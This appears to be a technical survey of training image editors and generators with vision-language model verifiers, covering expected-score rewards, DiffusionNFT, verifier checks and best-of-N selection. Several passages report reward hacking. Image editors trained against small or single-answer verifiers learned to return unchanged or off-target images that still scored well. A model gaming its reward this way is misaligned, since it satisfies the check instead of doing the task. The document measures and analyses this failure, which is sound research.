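*Learning 3D Editing without Paired Supervision via Generative Prior Distillation* (Wen, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 3D models of objects. An ordinary image editor first edits a picture of the object from one viewpoint, and the 3D editor learns to match the edited picture pixel by pixel. A VLM then judges views that the picture doesn't cover, checking whether a side view follows the instruction and whether a back view still shows the same object. DMD keeps the object's shape plausible.

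Another VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored the results for 130 objects.

| Training | Instruction followed | Identity preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 80.4% | 88.4% |
| Pixels and DMD | 83.5% | 90.9% |
| Pixels and VLM | 86.9% | 90.1% |
| All three | 86.9% | 93.1% |

The VLM contributed less here than in NP-Edit because the edited picture already showed most of what was wanted. Removing only DMD didn't make the scores fall sharply, as it did in NP-Edit, probably because matching the edited picture constrained the editor. But examples without DMD had inconsistent shapes, and when the VLM was removed too, their objects collapsed severely.

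Asking both questions worked better than asking either one alone. With only the editing question, the instruction score fell to 83.9%. The finished system has broader evidence behind it than NP-Edit. Three different VLM judges ranked the system first among the methods compared, and so did 50 people who each rated 20 edits.

### Tuning a generator for one prompt

*Dual-Process Image Generation* used VLM gradients before NP-Edit, but to make images from text. For each prompt, it trains a small set of added weights until the VLM gives the desired answer to a question about the image. If the prompt is a pen in a glass of water, the question can be whether the pen looks bent, as refraction requires. Training takes up to three minutes on one GPU.

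Flux Schnell's accuracy rose from 24% to 45% on CommonsenseT2I, a test of such unstated expectations for image generators. Having GPT-4o write a more detailed prompt instead raised accuracy to 51%, and combining the two methods raised it to 62%. GPT-4o also wrote the questions and judged the images, so the results depend heavily on one model.

The loss has no realism term. This probably does limited damage because the method adds few weights and trains for at most 100 rounds per run, compared with 10,000 for NP-Edit. Training still produced unintended solutions. For example, when the team drew a red line on a cartoon to show the VLM how thick the outlines should be, the generator also turned the outlines red.

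NP-Edit is trained once and then handles new photographs and instructions without further tuning. That longer training also makes a realism term necessary.

### Editing without feedback from a VLM

Tewel, Atzmon and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrap Your Generator*, trained an editor without asking a VLM whether its edits had worked. They use the knowledge of a frozen text-to-image generator, FLUX.1, in place of the editing question. The generator receives a noisy version of the edited image twice, once with a caption of the original photograph and once with a caption of the desired result. The difference between its two predictions gives a direction for the edit. For "a blue car on a street" and "a red car on a street", most of the prediction should stay the same and the car should change. The loss rewards the editor for moving in that direction:

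L_dir = 1 − cos(v_edit − v_source, v_target − v_source)

Each v is a prediction of how to remove the noise, made by either the editor or the frozen generator with one of the two captions. A second term keeps the editor's prediction close to v_target, because the cosine does not measure how large a change is.

A cycle loss replaces the question about whether the rest of the image was preserved. The editor has to reverse its edit, for example by making the car blue again, and recover the original photograph. If it had also redrawn the buildings, it would lack the information to restore them. Without the cycle loss, edits succeeded more often but preserved less of the source. The editor returned the photograph unchanged when it had no guidance from the frozen generator.

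Blurry predictions were a problem here too, because an editor that has to reverse an edit from a blurry image may learn to ignore that image. Tewel and colleagues run the editor through all its steps to get a clean image for the reverse edit, but send the gradient through the blurry one-step prediction. The editor can therefore keep its usual number of steps.

They compared it with FLUX.1 Kontext, an editor built on the same generator and trained on pairs. The judge was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so the scores are not comparable with NP-Edit's.

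| Type of edit | Bootstrap Your Generator | FLUX.1 Kontext |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 6.88 | 4.53 |
| People | 6.59 | 3.94 |
| Style | 6.95 | 5.90 |
| Colour | 7.55 | 7.47 |
| Replacing an object | 5.74 | 6.17 |
| Changing text | 2.10 | 5.44 |
| Removing an object | 1.91 | 6.94 |

With all eleven edit types in the test weighted equally, Kontext leads Bootstrap Your Generator by 5.98 to 5.75. Without removals and text changes, Bootstrap Your Generator leads by 6.59 to 5.94. Many edits therefore don't need a verifier, provided a caption can describe the result and the generator has already learned what it should look like.

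The method also works for video, where pairs are especially scarce. In a study, eight participants preferred its style changes to those of Ditto, an editor trained on a million video pairs, about 75% of the time. The researchers had first picked the best of four attempts by each method.

For image editing, a VLM still helped prepare the data, with Qwen3-VL writing the captions, instructions and reverse instructions. A mistake in a caption could therefore mislead the editor, but the editor can't learn to exploit a VLM's verdicts if training doesn't use them.

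Tewel and colleagues attribute the failure at removals to the captions, which omit the removed object but don't state that it should be gone. NP-Edit's realism term, which also relies on captions, failed at the same task. Asking a VLM directly about the object supplies the missing information, but NP-Edit still had difficulty with removals. On another benchmark, ImgEdit-Bench, it scored 2.71 for removals, against an average of 3.63 across all edit types. A sensible combination would use the frozen generator for most edits and ask a VLM only where the caption can't express the desired result.

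## Image editing learned from token-probability scores

NP-Edit passes a gradient back through the VLM. Edit-R1, which the UniWorld Team introduced in *UniWorld-V2* in October 2025, needs only a score for each edited image. It does not train the VLM, and its training data consists of 27,572 photographs and instructions without finished edits.

Training with Edit-R1 improved models that could already edit images. On GEdit-Bench, FLUX.1 Kontext rose from 6.00 to 6.74 out of 10, and Qwen-Image-Edit from 7.54 to 7.76. On ImgEdit-Bench, Kontext gained most on removals, rising from 3.09 to 3.91 out of 5. Captions describe this kind of edit badly. People also preferred the trained Kontext to the original for following instructions and for image quality.

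### From six digits to a reward

For each edit, the verifier receives the original photograph, the edited image, the instruction and some requirements for that type of edit. It is prompted to rate the edit from 0 to 5. A 0 means the edit changed the wrong object or failed completely, and a 5 means it changed the right object, met the requirements and looks good.

The program combines the probabilities p(k) of the six digits into the expected score:

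s = Σ k · p(k), for k = 0 to 5

The reward is s divided by 5. If the VLM assigns a probability of 10% to "3", 60% to "4" and 30% to "5", s is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2, and the reward is 0.84. As with NP-Edit's questions, computing the reward takes only one pass through the VLM.

### Learning from good and bad edits

Edit-R1 trains the editor with DiffusionNFT (Diffusion Negative-aware Fine-Tuning), a method by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025). An old version of the editor makes the images, and a new version learns from them.

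1. The old model makes several edits for one photograph and instruction. Edit-R1 uses 12.
2. The verifier scores them, and the program converts each score s into a number r between 0 and 1:

   r = ½ + ½ · clip((s − mean) / Z, −1, 1)

   Z is a measure of how spread out the scores are, and clip cuts off anything below −1 or above 1. An average edit gets 0.5.
3. The program mixes each finished edit with random noise. Both models predict the velocity, which is the direction from the image to the noise. The program knows the true velocity v, because it added the noise itself.
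4. It combines the two predictions in two ways:

   v⁺ = (1 − β)v_old + βv_new

   v⁻ = (1 + β)v_old − βv_new
5. It adjusts the new model to reduce the loss

L = r‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r)‖v⁻ − v‖²
6. The old model's weights move part of the way towards the new model's, and the next round begins.

The number r works like the probability that an edit is good, so an edit with r = 0.8 counts as 80% good and 20% bad. The first term of the loss pulls the new model towards good edits, and the second pushes it away from bad ones.

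Edit-R1 sets β to 1. Then v⁺ is simply the new model's prediction, and v⁻ is 2v_old − v_new, its mirror image on the other side of the old prediction. Suppose that the old model predicts 0.5 for one pixel and the true velocity for a particular edit is 0.7. If the edit is good (r = 1), the loss is lowest when the new model predicts 0.7. If it is bad (r = 0), the mirror image has to reach 0.7, so the new model's best prediction is 0.3. If it is average, the two terms cancel out and the best prediction remains 0.5. For a single edit, the loss is lowest at

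v_new = v_old + (2r − 1)(v − v_old) / β

With β = 1, the prediction therefore moves 60% of the way towards an edit with r = 0.8. A smaller β mixes more of the old prediction into v⁺, so the new model's prediction has to move further for the mixture to reach the same value. With β = 0.5, the new model would have to predict 0.9 for the good edit.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, rewards collapsed almost immediately without the second term. Training also depended on how quickly they updated the old model toward the new one. It progressed fast and then collapsed when they replaced the old model completely after each round, and it took impractically long when they updated the old model too slowly. They settled on quick updates at first and slower ones later.

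Unlike Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT needs only the finished images and their scores, so it works with any sampler. It raised the GenEval accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 24% to 98% in about 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 95%. The 24% starting point is artificially low because Zheng and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. With guidance, the model starts at 63%. Across four rewards, DiffusionNFT was still 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO.

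### Why reasoning lowered agreement

In a comparison of six scoring methods with human annotators, the expected score agreed with the annotators more often than the probability of "Yes" or the written number did. Random guessing would be right for 50% of pairs.

| Score | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Expected score | 74.7% |
| Probability of Yes | 67.0% |
| UnifiedReward, a VLM trained to judge images | 65.5% |
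| Expected score after written reasoning | 63.4% |
| Written number after written reasoning | 62.4% |
| Written number | 60.8% |

All six percentages match whole numbers of pairs out of 194, so the test probably had about that many. Each figure would then have a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. The expected score's lead over the written number is large enough to take seriously, but the order of the entries between them is uncertain.

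The expected score did 11 points worse with reasoning, when the prompt asked for a concise analysis of the image before the rating. The UniWorld Team thinks the VLM relied too much on its own text, which can drift from what the image shows, and gave too little weight to small visual details.

But reasoning doesn't seem to have made the judgments themselves worse, since the written number agreed with people slightly more often after reasoning. Instead, once the VLM has written that the car is now red and the street unchanged, it may put nearly all the probability on "5". The expected score then contains hardly more information than the digit, which would explain why the two agreed with people about equally often after reasoning.

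Other experiments suggest that reasoning helps when the VLM writes its score. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained VLMs to score edits and found that reasoning first raised the accuracy of the smallest model from 62.1% to 65.9%. GPT-5, used untrained, improved from 74.1% to 75.5%. *MT-EditFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained editors to carry out three instructions in a row, using written scores from an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B as part of the reward. The VLM sometimes gave poor edits high scores when it didn't reason first. Reasoning made its scores more accurate on average but more variable between attempts, and the editor learned better from them.

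Averaging several scores can restore the lost gradations. When Luo and colleagues ran their smallest model four times on each edit and averaged the scores, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 72.7%. The average estimates the expected score over several lines of reasoning. It also breaks ties, which their test counts as errors. The four passes take more computation than reading one set of probabilities, but they share the work of processing the images.

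### When tiny differences look large

When every attempt succeeds, dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies noise. This can happen in DiffusionNFT as well as GRPO. If four successful edits score 0.96, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.98, the mean is 0.9675 and the standard deviation is only 0.0083.

| Score | Distance from mean, in standard deviations | r | r if Z = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | −0.9 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
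| 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 0.96 | −0.9 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 0.98 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

With the group's own standard deviation as Z, DiffusionNFT would treat two successful edits as 95% bad. If the 0.98 came from a slightly brighter sky, the editor would learn to brighten skies. With the fixed Z of 0.2 in the last column, the four edits have almost no effect on training.

Edit-R1 drops a group if its mean score is above 0.9 and its spread is below 0.05. The paper calls this spread a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another, but the group in the table would be dropped either way. Edit-R1 keeps groups in which every attempt fails with nearly the same score, although their differences may also be noise. One possible reason is that a small difference between failures can be the first sign of progress.

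With the filter, Qwen-Image-Edit's score on GEdit-Bench rose from 7.74 to 7.76. Elsewhere the paper gives the earlier score as 7.72, which would make the gain 0.04. Either gain could be due to chance. The benefit may also have been small because there was little amplification to remove. The paper names the standard deviation of all rewards as a possible Z, which would be much larger than the spread within a group of successful edits.

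### Small verifiers and reward hacking

The choice of verifier mattered more than the filter. Training with a 7-billion-parameter VLM raised Qwen-Image-Edit's score from 7.54 to 7.66, and training with a 32-billion-parameter one raised it to 7.74. With a 3-billion-parameter verifier, the editing model hacked the reward, producing images that departed from the original photograph. The 7-billion-parameter verifier reduced this problem.

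The UniWorld Team also found that the variance of the rewards collapsed early in training with the two smaller verifiers but stayed high throughout with the largest. The team concludes that low variance caused the hacking, because an editing model stops exploring when all its attempts earn similar rewards.

The causation could also run the other way, with hacking lowering the variance. An editor that has found a type of image the verifier always accepts will produce more images of that type, so the scores will vary less. The larger verifier probably also judged edits more accurately, which would reduce hacking whatever the variance. High variance is useful only if it reflects quality, since a verifier that gave random scores would also maintain high variance.

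Other teams' experiments give this view mixed support. Luo and colleagues trained two verifiers on the same edits, one with ratings from GPT-4.1 and the other with ratings from GPT-5. They were almost equally accurate, at 63.7% and 63.8%, but the GPT-4.1 version's scores were more spread out. The editor trained with that version scored 6.38, against 6.29 for the other, and also scored higher when GPT-5 was the judge.

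*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference in variance but almost no difference in results. After 300 training steps, the standard deviation within groups had fallen by 15% with their own verifier and by 51% with the largest EditScore model. The two editors' final scores on ImgEdit-Bench were 4.52 and 4.51. Falling variance may be a useful warning, but keeping variance high doesn't by itself produce a better editor.

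### Whether the verifier needs training

Luo and colleagues published EditScore a month before Edit-R1 and came to the opposite conclusion about untrained verifiers. They argue that even the largest open VLMs fail to provide an effective reward, so they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on edits that GPT-4.1 had rated. Their verifier gives one score for following the instruction and preserving the rest of the image, and another for image quality. The reward is the square root of the product of the two scores.

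To test it, they built a benchmark of 3,072 comparisons, in which pairs of experts discussed the edits and agreed on a ranking. They then trained the same editor, OmniGen2, with different verifiers.

| Verifier | Correct comparisons (overall quality) | Editor on GEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 43.2% | 6.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 62.1% | 6.42 |
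| EditScore-7B, four passes | 72.7% | 6.68 |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70.5% | 6.73 |

The small untrained VLM failed as a reward. The large one improved the editor, although training with it was less stable. The gain was slight on GEdit-Bench, but on ImgEdit-Bench the editor's score rose from 3.40 to 3.60, close to the 3.63 achieved with EditScore.

The untrained models in this test also wrote their scores after reasoning, and a tie counted as wrong, which is how a VLM can score below 50%. Edit-R1 improved its editors with untrained VLMs by using the expected score instead of a written one, so the disagreement may come as much from how each team obtained the score as from training. The two studies' percentages aren't comparable, because the edits and counting rules differ. A direct test would apply the expected score to EditScore's benchmark.

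Newer models haven't removed the gap for small VLMs. On the same benchmark, Bai and colleagues report 57.1% for an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B and 50.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. Their own verifier, trained to write a checklist for each edit before scoring it, reached 77.3%. But an untrained Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.1%, so a strong enough general model doesn't need the extra training. The remaining argument for training is cost. One training step in Luo and colleagues' setup requires 576 scores, and querying a proprietary model that many times at every step would be expensive. Their small verifier supplied the scores in about 18 seconds on eight GPUs, with four passes per edit.

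After training, EditScore still scores some edits too low and others too high. It gave 0 out of 25 to an edit for the instruction "Make the man handsome" because it overlooked some subtle skin smoothing. Another instruction was to remove a radiator and turn a black and white cat brown. The editor removed the radiator but left orange artifacts on the cat, yet EditScore gave it 22 out of 25 for following the instruction. An image quality score of only 5 pulled the reward down to about 10.5, whereas an ordinary average would have given 13.5.

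### Checking the verifier's claims

An expected score comes without reasons, so nobody can check whether it is based on something in the image. *Evaluation-Verification Reward for Consistent Multi-Reference Image Editing* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check for edits that combine several pictures, such as putting a watch from one photograph on a runner in another. Its method, EVR, judges each result on five criteria: whether the object still looks the same, whether the scene does, whether the two fit together, whether the edit follows the instruction, and image quality.

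1. For each criterion, a VLM writes five short assessments, each with a score from 1 to 5.
2. A second call to a VLM, which can be the same model, receives the images and the five assessments. It lists the claims in them and checks each one against the images.
3. The program discards assessments that the images don't support and averages the remaining scores. If none remain, it averages all five.
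4. It multiplies the five averages and takes the fifth root, so that one very low score pulls down the whole reward.

In the watch example, the editor placed the watch face sideways, so the runner couldn't read it. Simpler methods, including the expected score, gave the edit between 4.4 and 5, and some of the written assessments praised the lighting and the seamless fit. The check discarded those assessments and kept the one that mentioned the orientation, for a final score of 3.

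Averaging alone would have hidden a single correct assessment among several incorrect ones. Miao and colleagues found that when the VLM wrote one assessment, it was valid in 70% of cases. When it wrote five, at least one was valid in 89% of cases. If the errors had been independent, that figure would have been 99.8%, so the VLM evidently makes many of the same mistakes systematically.

The next table compares the methods on agreement with human judgments, all on multi-picture edits.

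| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All criteria in one answer, with reasoning | 0.473 |
| Each criterion separately, written score | 0.578 |
| Each criterion separately, with short reasoning | 0.629 |
| Expected score | 0.643 |
| Average of five scores with reasoning | 0.659 |
| EVR | 0.707 |

Reasoning also improved the written score here. The expected score still beat a single reasoned answer, but by less than on the single-photograph edits in Edit-R1's test. Too much reasoning seems to hurt, however. When Miao and colleagues replaced the first VLM with a version that reasons at length, the trained editor's overall score fell from 0.79 to 0.74.

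Judging all criteria in one answer led to reward hacking. The editor learned to return the picture of the scene unchanged, which scored 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the scene and 1.42 for following the instruction.

The differences were smaller when the team used the rewards to train Qwen-Image-Edit and had a stronger VLM, Qwen3.5-plus, judge the results.

| Reward used in training | Same object | Same scene | Fit | Instruction | Quality | Overall (0–1) |
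|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.35 | 4.62 | 2.22 | 3.27 | 4.18 | 0.56 |
| Expected score | 4.02 | 4.55 | 2.54 | 3.83 | 4.23 | 0.65 |
| EVR without the check | 4.11 | 4.57 | 2.52 | 3.93 | 4.18 | 0.66 |
| EVR | 4.36 | 4.51 | 2.63 | 3.98 | 4.15 | 0.68 |

The expected score achieved three quarters of EVR's overall gain. It fell behind mainly on following the instruction and on keeping the object the same, which is judged by comparing details across pictures. It did slightly better than EVR on preserving the scene and on image quality. These results support Miao and colleagues' description of token-probability scores as weak where a judgment needs reasoning, but the gap is modest.

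Twelve evaluators preferred the EVR-trained editor to the original in 65% of comparisons. That confirms that training helped, but they didn't compare the EVR-trained editor with the one trained on expected scores.

EVR requires 25 assessments and 5 checks per image, each generating written text, while the expected score requires one token per criterion. The team ran these calls in parallel with the editor's training and reports that they added little delay, with a full run taking about 150 GPU-hours. The extra computation is harder to justify for edits to a single photograph, where the verifier has less to compare.

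## Choosing the best of sixteen images

A verifier can also improve results without any training, through best-of-N selection, which generates N images and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Bhatnagar tested how many images a base generator needs for the best of them to match one image from the same generator after reinforcement learning.

The base generator is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The trained generator is the public model that Liu and colleagues produced with Flow-GRPO and a small KL penalty. Its reward came from the object detector that the GenEval benchmark uses, so the study compares a VLM used for selection with a detector used for training. The study doesn't show how well the generator would have done if a VLM had supplied the reward.

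### GenEval's rules and their errors

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 prompts of six types, which ask for one object, two objects, a count, a colour, a position or two coloured objects. A program checks each generated image in four steps.

1. A detector trained on photographs of 80 kinds of everyday objects draws a box around each object it finds. It needs a confidence of 0.3, or 0.9 when the prompt asks for a count.
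2. For a position, the program compares the centres of the two boxes. A bench is left of a bear only if its centre is far enough to the left, relative to the size of the boxes.
3. For a colour, the program cuts out the object, turns the background grey and has CLIP choose the best-matching colour name.
4. The image is correct only if it passes every check that applies.

In 2023 the program agreed with people on 83% of images, and people agreed with each other on 88%. Image generators did worst on positions, and the best one tested got 15% of them right.

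That agreement has since weakened. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that GenEval gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image a score of 75.4%, while people gave it 93.1%. With more detailed versions of the prompts, people gave it 96.7%, which leaves the benchmark little room to measure progress. The position rule is also flawed, because it would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, where the two objects' boxes overlap heavily. Of the 227 images that GenEval rejected in *EPIC*, GPT-5.5 judged 190 correct.

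Image generators still have trouble with spatial relations, even when people judge the results. On the harder prompts of GenEval 2, such as four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows, the best of eight generators got everything right in 35.8% of cases. Kamath and colleagues found that the generators did worst on spatial relations, counts and actions such as chasing.

### How the comparison worked

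Bhatnagar used 398 new prompts in GenEval's style. Of these, 258 describe harder combinations of objects that the reward's detector can recognize, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". The other 140 involve objects it can't recognize, such as a crown and a sunflower.

The zero-shot verifier, InternVL3.5-8B, answers VQAScore's single yes/no question about each image, and the program keeps the image with the highest probability of "Yes". Scoring images one at a time avoids the bias towards the first or second image that can distort direct comparisons.

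Two other models judge the results. The first, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers separate questions about each object, count, colour and position. The second combines OWLv2, a detector not used in the training, with GenEval's rules and CLIP colour check. An image counts as correct only if both judges accept it.

Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar wrote a plan that set the verifier, the number of images, the joint rule and one main test. The test was whether best-of-16 is as accurate as a single image from the trained generator. The plan is a time-stamped entry in a private repository, which is weaker than public registration but still guards against choosing the test after seeing the results.

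Each prompt had at least 32 stored images from each generator. A single random draw of 16 would have added noise, so Bhatnagar averaged over all possible draws. If the verifier's scores put *n* images in order, the image at rank *j* wins when the draw includes it and none of the images above it. The probability of that is

P(j) = C(n − j, N − 1) / C(n, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four images and best-of-2, the top image wins half of the draws, the second a third and the third a sixth. If only the second image is correct, the expected accuracy is one third.

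| Image the user gets | Correct by both judges |
|---|---|
| One base image | 41.2% |
| Best of 16 base images, chosen by CLIP | 47.2% |
| Best of 16 base images, chosen by the VLM | 58.8% |
| One trained image | 68.0% |
| Best of 16 base images, perfect verifier | 75.6% |
| Best of 16 trained images, chosen by the VLM | 77.8% |

Using the VLM to choose the best of 16 images from the base generator closed about two thirds of the gap to the trained generator, but accuracy was still 9.3 points lower than with a single image from the trained generator (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). Doubling to 32 images raised accuracy only to 60.3%. Images chosen by CLIP were barely better than a random image from the base generator. Selection with the VLM also improved the trained generator's results, so selection and training can be combined.

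A hypothetical perfect verifier, which always finds an image that both judges accept if there is one, would need only 7.5 base images on average to match one trained image. For about 17% of the prompts, the 16 images included a correct one that the VLM did not choose.

Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, report a better result for the base generator. They gave both generators the same number of attempts on GenEval 2 and chose the best image using the evaluation score itself. With one image, the base generator scored 0.180 and the trained one 0.235. The base generator had caught up at 32 images, and at 128 it scored 0.685 to the trained generator's 0.666.

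Their explanation starts from the spread of scores that each generator achieves on a prompt. If ΔQ(u) is the trained generator's advantage at position u in that spread, from 0 for the worst image to 1 for the best, then its advantage in best-of-N is

A_N = ∫₀¹ ΔQ(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

A single image has a 10% chance of being in the top tenth of a model's outputs, while the best of 16 has an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81). Training that improves typical images but not the best ones therefore loses its advantage as the number of images to choose from grows.

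Wang and Ying's test uses the same VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, to select images and to evaluate them, so an image it wrongly accepts is more likely to be selected and then counts as a success. Bhatnagar separated selection from evaluation for this reason. Even when a perfect verifier selected from 32 images for each generator, Bhatnagar's judges scored the trained generator 11.8 points above the other, down from 26.8 points with one image each.

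### The size of the gap depends on the judge

Separating the roles did not settle the comparison, because Bhatnagar's two judges gave different results. Best-of-16 was clearly worse than the trained generator under the detector judge, but not significantly different under the VLM judge. Bhatnagar therefore had people look at one image from each for every prompt, without knowing which generator had made which image.

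| Judged by | Best of 16 | One trained image | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |
| VLM judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |

All three rows cover the same 796 images, and the differences are calculated from unrounded figures. The interval for people runs from −10.3 to −0.8, so this check alone leaves the size of the gap uncertain. A second check, planned before anyone drew its images, found a gap of 6.5 points (2.0 to 11.1). None of the labellers was among the study's authors, and two of them agreed on 98 of 100 images that both labelled.

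The VLM judge did not detect the gap because it makes some of the same errors as the verifier. It accepted 95.0% of the correct images, both for those the verifier had picked and for those from the trained generator. Among the images that people called wrong, it accepted 34.7% of the verifier's picks but only 18.8% of the trained generator's images. When a wrong image wins against 15 others, its fault tends to be one that a VLM overlooks, such as a mouse lying inside a bowl instead of beside it, and a second VLM is likely to overlook it too.

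The false positives are enough to hide the gap that people found between best-of-16 and the trained generator. Best-of-16 was wrong on 29.6% of prompts, and accepting 34.7% of those images added 10.3 percentage points to its score. The trained generator was wrong on 24.1%, and accepting 18.8% of those images added 4.5 points. Best-of-16 therefore gained 5.8 points more from false positives, which cancels the 5.5-point gap.

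Other VLM judges made the same mistake. Idefics3-8B, which has a different language model, accepted 32.2% of the wrong picks and 17.7% of the wrong trained images. Qwen3-VL-32B, four times the size of the original judge, accepted 33.1% and 14.6%. In the second check, raising the original judge's threshold from 0.5 to 0.82 barely helped. The share of wrong picks it accepted fell from 40.9% to 40.0%, and the share of wrong trained images fell from 6.7% to 5.6%.

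The detector judge erred in the other direction. It accepted 89.7% of the trained generator's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct picks. Most of this difference came from prompts with colours, where the judge used the same CLIP classifier as the reward. Replacing that classifier with one trained elsewhere reduced the bias in one check and hardly changed it in the other. Training may have taught the generator to paint colours that easily pass this kind of check, though Bhatnagar did not test that explanation. GenEval's own reward was even more biased. On prompts with known objects, it gave a gap of 16.7 points, while people found a gap of 5.8.

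VLM judges can also hide differences between generators when no verifier has selected the images. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generators on counting, with prompts for objects such as chairs and for parts such as dresser drawers. Every VLM set-up tried found a smaller difference between the generators than people did, by 7.5 to 25 points. With a third generator added, all four set-ups tested ranked it and one of the others in the wrong order. Even GPT-5.5 gave the right number of leaflets on only about 60% of the clover images that people could count. The paper's own authors did the human counts, but two of them agreed on 98% of the counts where both considered the image countable.

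### Why an accurate verifier can pick wrong images

As with the untrained robot arm, even a fairly accurate verifier can accept more wrong outputs than correct ones when successes are rare. Suppose that 10% of a generator's images are correct, and that the verifier accepts 95% of the correct images and 19% of the wrong ones. Among 1,000 images:

- 100 are correct, and the verifier accepts 95 of them.
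- 900 are wrong, and the verifier accepts 171 of them.

Only 95 (about 36%) of the 266 accepted images are correct. If half of the images were correct to begin with, the same verifier would accept 475 correct images and 95 wrong ones, so 83% of those it accepted would be correct.

If each image has a 10% chance of being correct, a set of 16 has an 81% chance of containing at least one correct image. But the verifier accepts, on average, 1.5 correct images and 2.7 wrong ones. Drawing more images increases both numbers in the same proportion. Best-of-N does better than a random choice among the accepted images only if the correct ones also score higher than the wrong ones.

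Bhatnagar's hardest prompts were 156 that at least one of the two generators rarely solved. On these, a single image from the base generator was correct 5.4% of the time by the joint rule. When the VLM verifier chose from 128 images, accuracy reached 30.9% and had stopped rising as images were added. A perfect verifier would have reached 76.9%. A single image from the trained generator was correct 36.1% of the time.

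Developers who want to limit such errors often set a threshold on single images and reject anything below it. *Calibrate What You SHIP* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this threshold may not limit errors as intended when the system chooses among several images for each prompt. Suppose that images for an easy prompt pass half the time and images for a hard prompt pass a tenth of the time. With one attempt each, the easy prompt is five times as likely to produce a passing image. With 16 attempts each, almost all easy prompts and 81% of hard ones produce at least one, so hard prompts account for far more of what users receive.

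Yin and colleagues tested a system that generates up to 16 images and releases the first one that passes. They measured risk on a scale from 0 to 1, using a second VLM to score the images on each requirement in the prompt, and aimed for a risk of at most 0.30. When they set the passing threshold using individual images, the risk rose from 0.234 with up to four attempts to 0.310 with up to 16. They then set the threshold by running the whole procedure on separate prompts and measuring the risk of the images it released, which reduced the risk to 0.162. People found at least one fault in 28% of the released images, down from 38%.

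With the stricter threshold, the system produced an image for only 44% of prompts, down from 57%. Most of the improvement came from no longer treating many images of the same prompt as independent evidence, as the first threshold had. Using one image per prompt alone lowered the risk to 0.196.

### Left, right, above and below

The average gap in Bhatnagar's study combines two very different results. The table shows the human-judged accuracy of the chosen image from the base model minus that of one image from the trained model, in percentage points.

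| Who chooses the base image | All prompts | No position asked for | Position asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B verifier, 16 images, first check | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| 8B verifier, 16 images, second check | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38B verifier, 16 images, second check | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Both judges together, 32 images | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, 8 images | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

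Selection did about as well as training on the 319 prompts that didn't specify a position. On the 79 that did, such as "a crown right of a sunflower", the trained generator was far ahead whichever selector picked the image. The overall gap therefore depends on the mix of prompts. About one prompt in five specified a position, so in the first check selection trailed overall by 0.2 × 36.7 − 0.8 × 2.2, or about 5.6 points. If half had specified one, it would have trailed by about 17 points.

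The last row shows that the verifier is not the main problem on position prompts. A person checking eight images from the base generator found a correct one for only 52% of these prompts, while a single image from the trained generator was correct for 92%. On prompts that didn't specify a position, three base images were enough to match one trained image. The comparison somewhat favours the base generator, because its images had up to eight chances to be accepted by mistake and the trained image had one. This makes the result for position prompts more convincing, but weakens the result for the others.

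The base generator sometimes produces a correct layout if it has enough attempts. Given 128 attempts at each of the 398 prompts, the trained generator solved 20 that the base generator missed, and the base generator solved three that the trained one missed. Thirteen of the 20 specify a position. With 1,024 attempts, the base generator solved 10 of the 20. Most of the other 10 combine a position with unusual colours, such as the green laptop and the pink pizza.

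Training seems to help by changing the layout early in the sampling process. Bhatnagar took 33 prompts with a large gain from training and had one generator start each image and the other finish it. The images kept 89% of the gain when the trained generator did only the first 8 of the 40 steps, and 30% when it did only the last 32.

The detector reward probably suits this problem. Comparing the centres of two boxes gives a definite answer about left and right, and every test prompt is worded like the training prompts. Bhatnagar cites other work in which generators trained on GenEval did poorly on more complex relations and lost accuracy on reworded prompts, so the advantage may be smaller for instructions that people write themselves. Training also did little for combinations missing from the training prompts, which never asked for counts of two kinds of object. When a prompt did ask for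 two counts, such as three books and four bottles, people found best-of-16 correct in 37% of cases and the trained generator in 18%.

### Larger verifiers and longer searches

With the 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 as the verifier, people found a gap of only 2.3 points, with an interval from 7.0 points behind to 2.5 points ahead. On the same sets of images, its choices were 4.3 points better than the 8B version's.

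Part of that gain may be luck, because people labelled only one random set of 16 images per prompt. Averaged over all possible sets, the joint rule gave 58.8% for the 8B verifier, 61.8% for a 14B version and 59.6% for the 38B one, so the largest verifier scored only 0.8 points higher than the smallest. The joint rule also makes errors, especially on colours, so these results don't rule out a real improvement. Settling the question would require human labels on several more sets.

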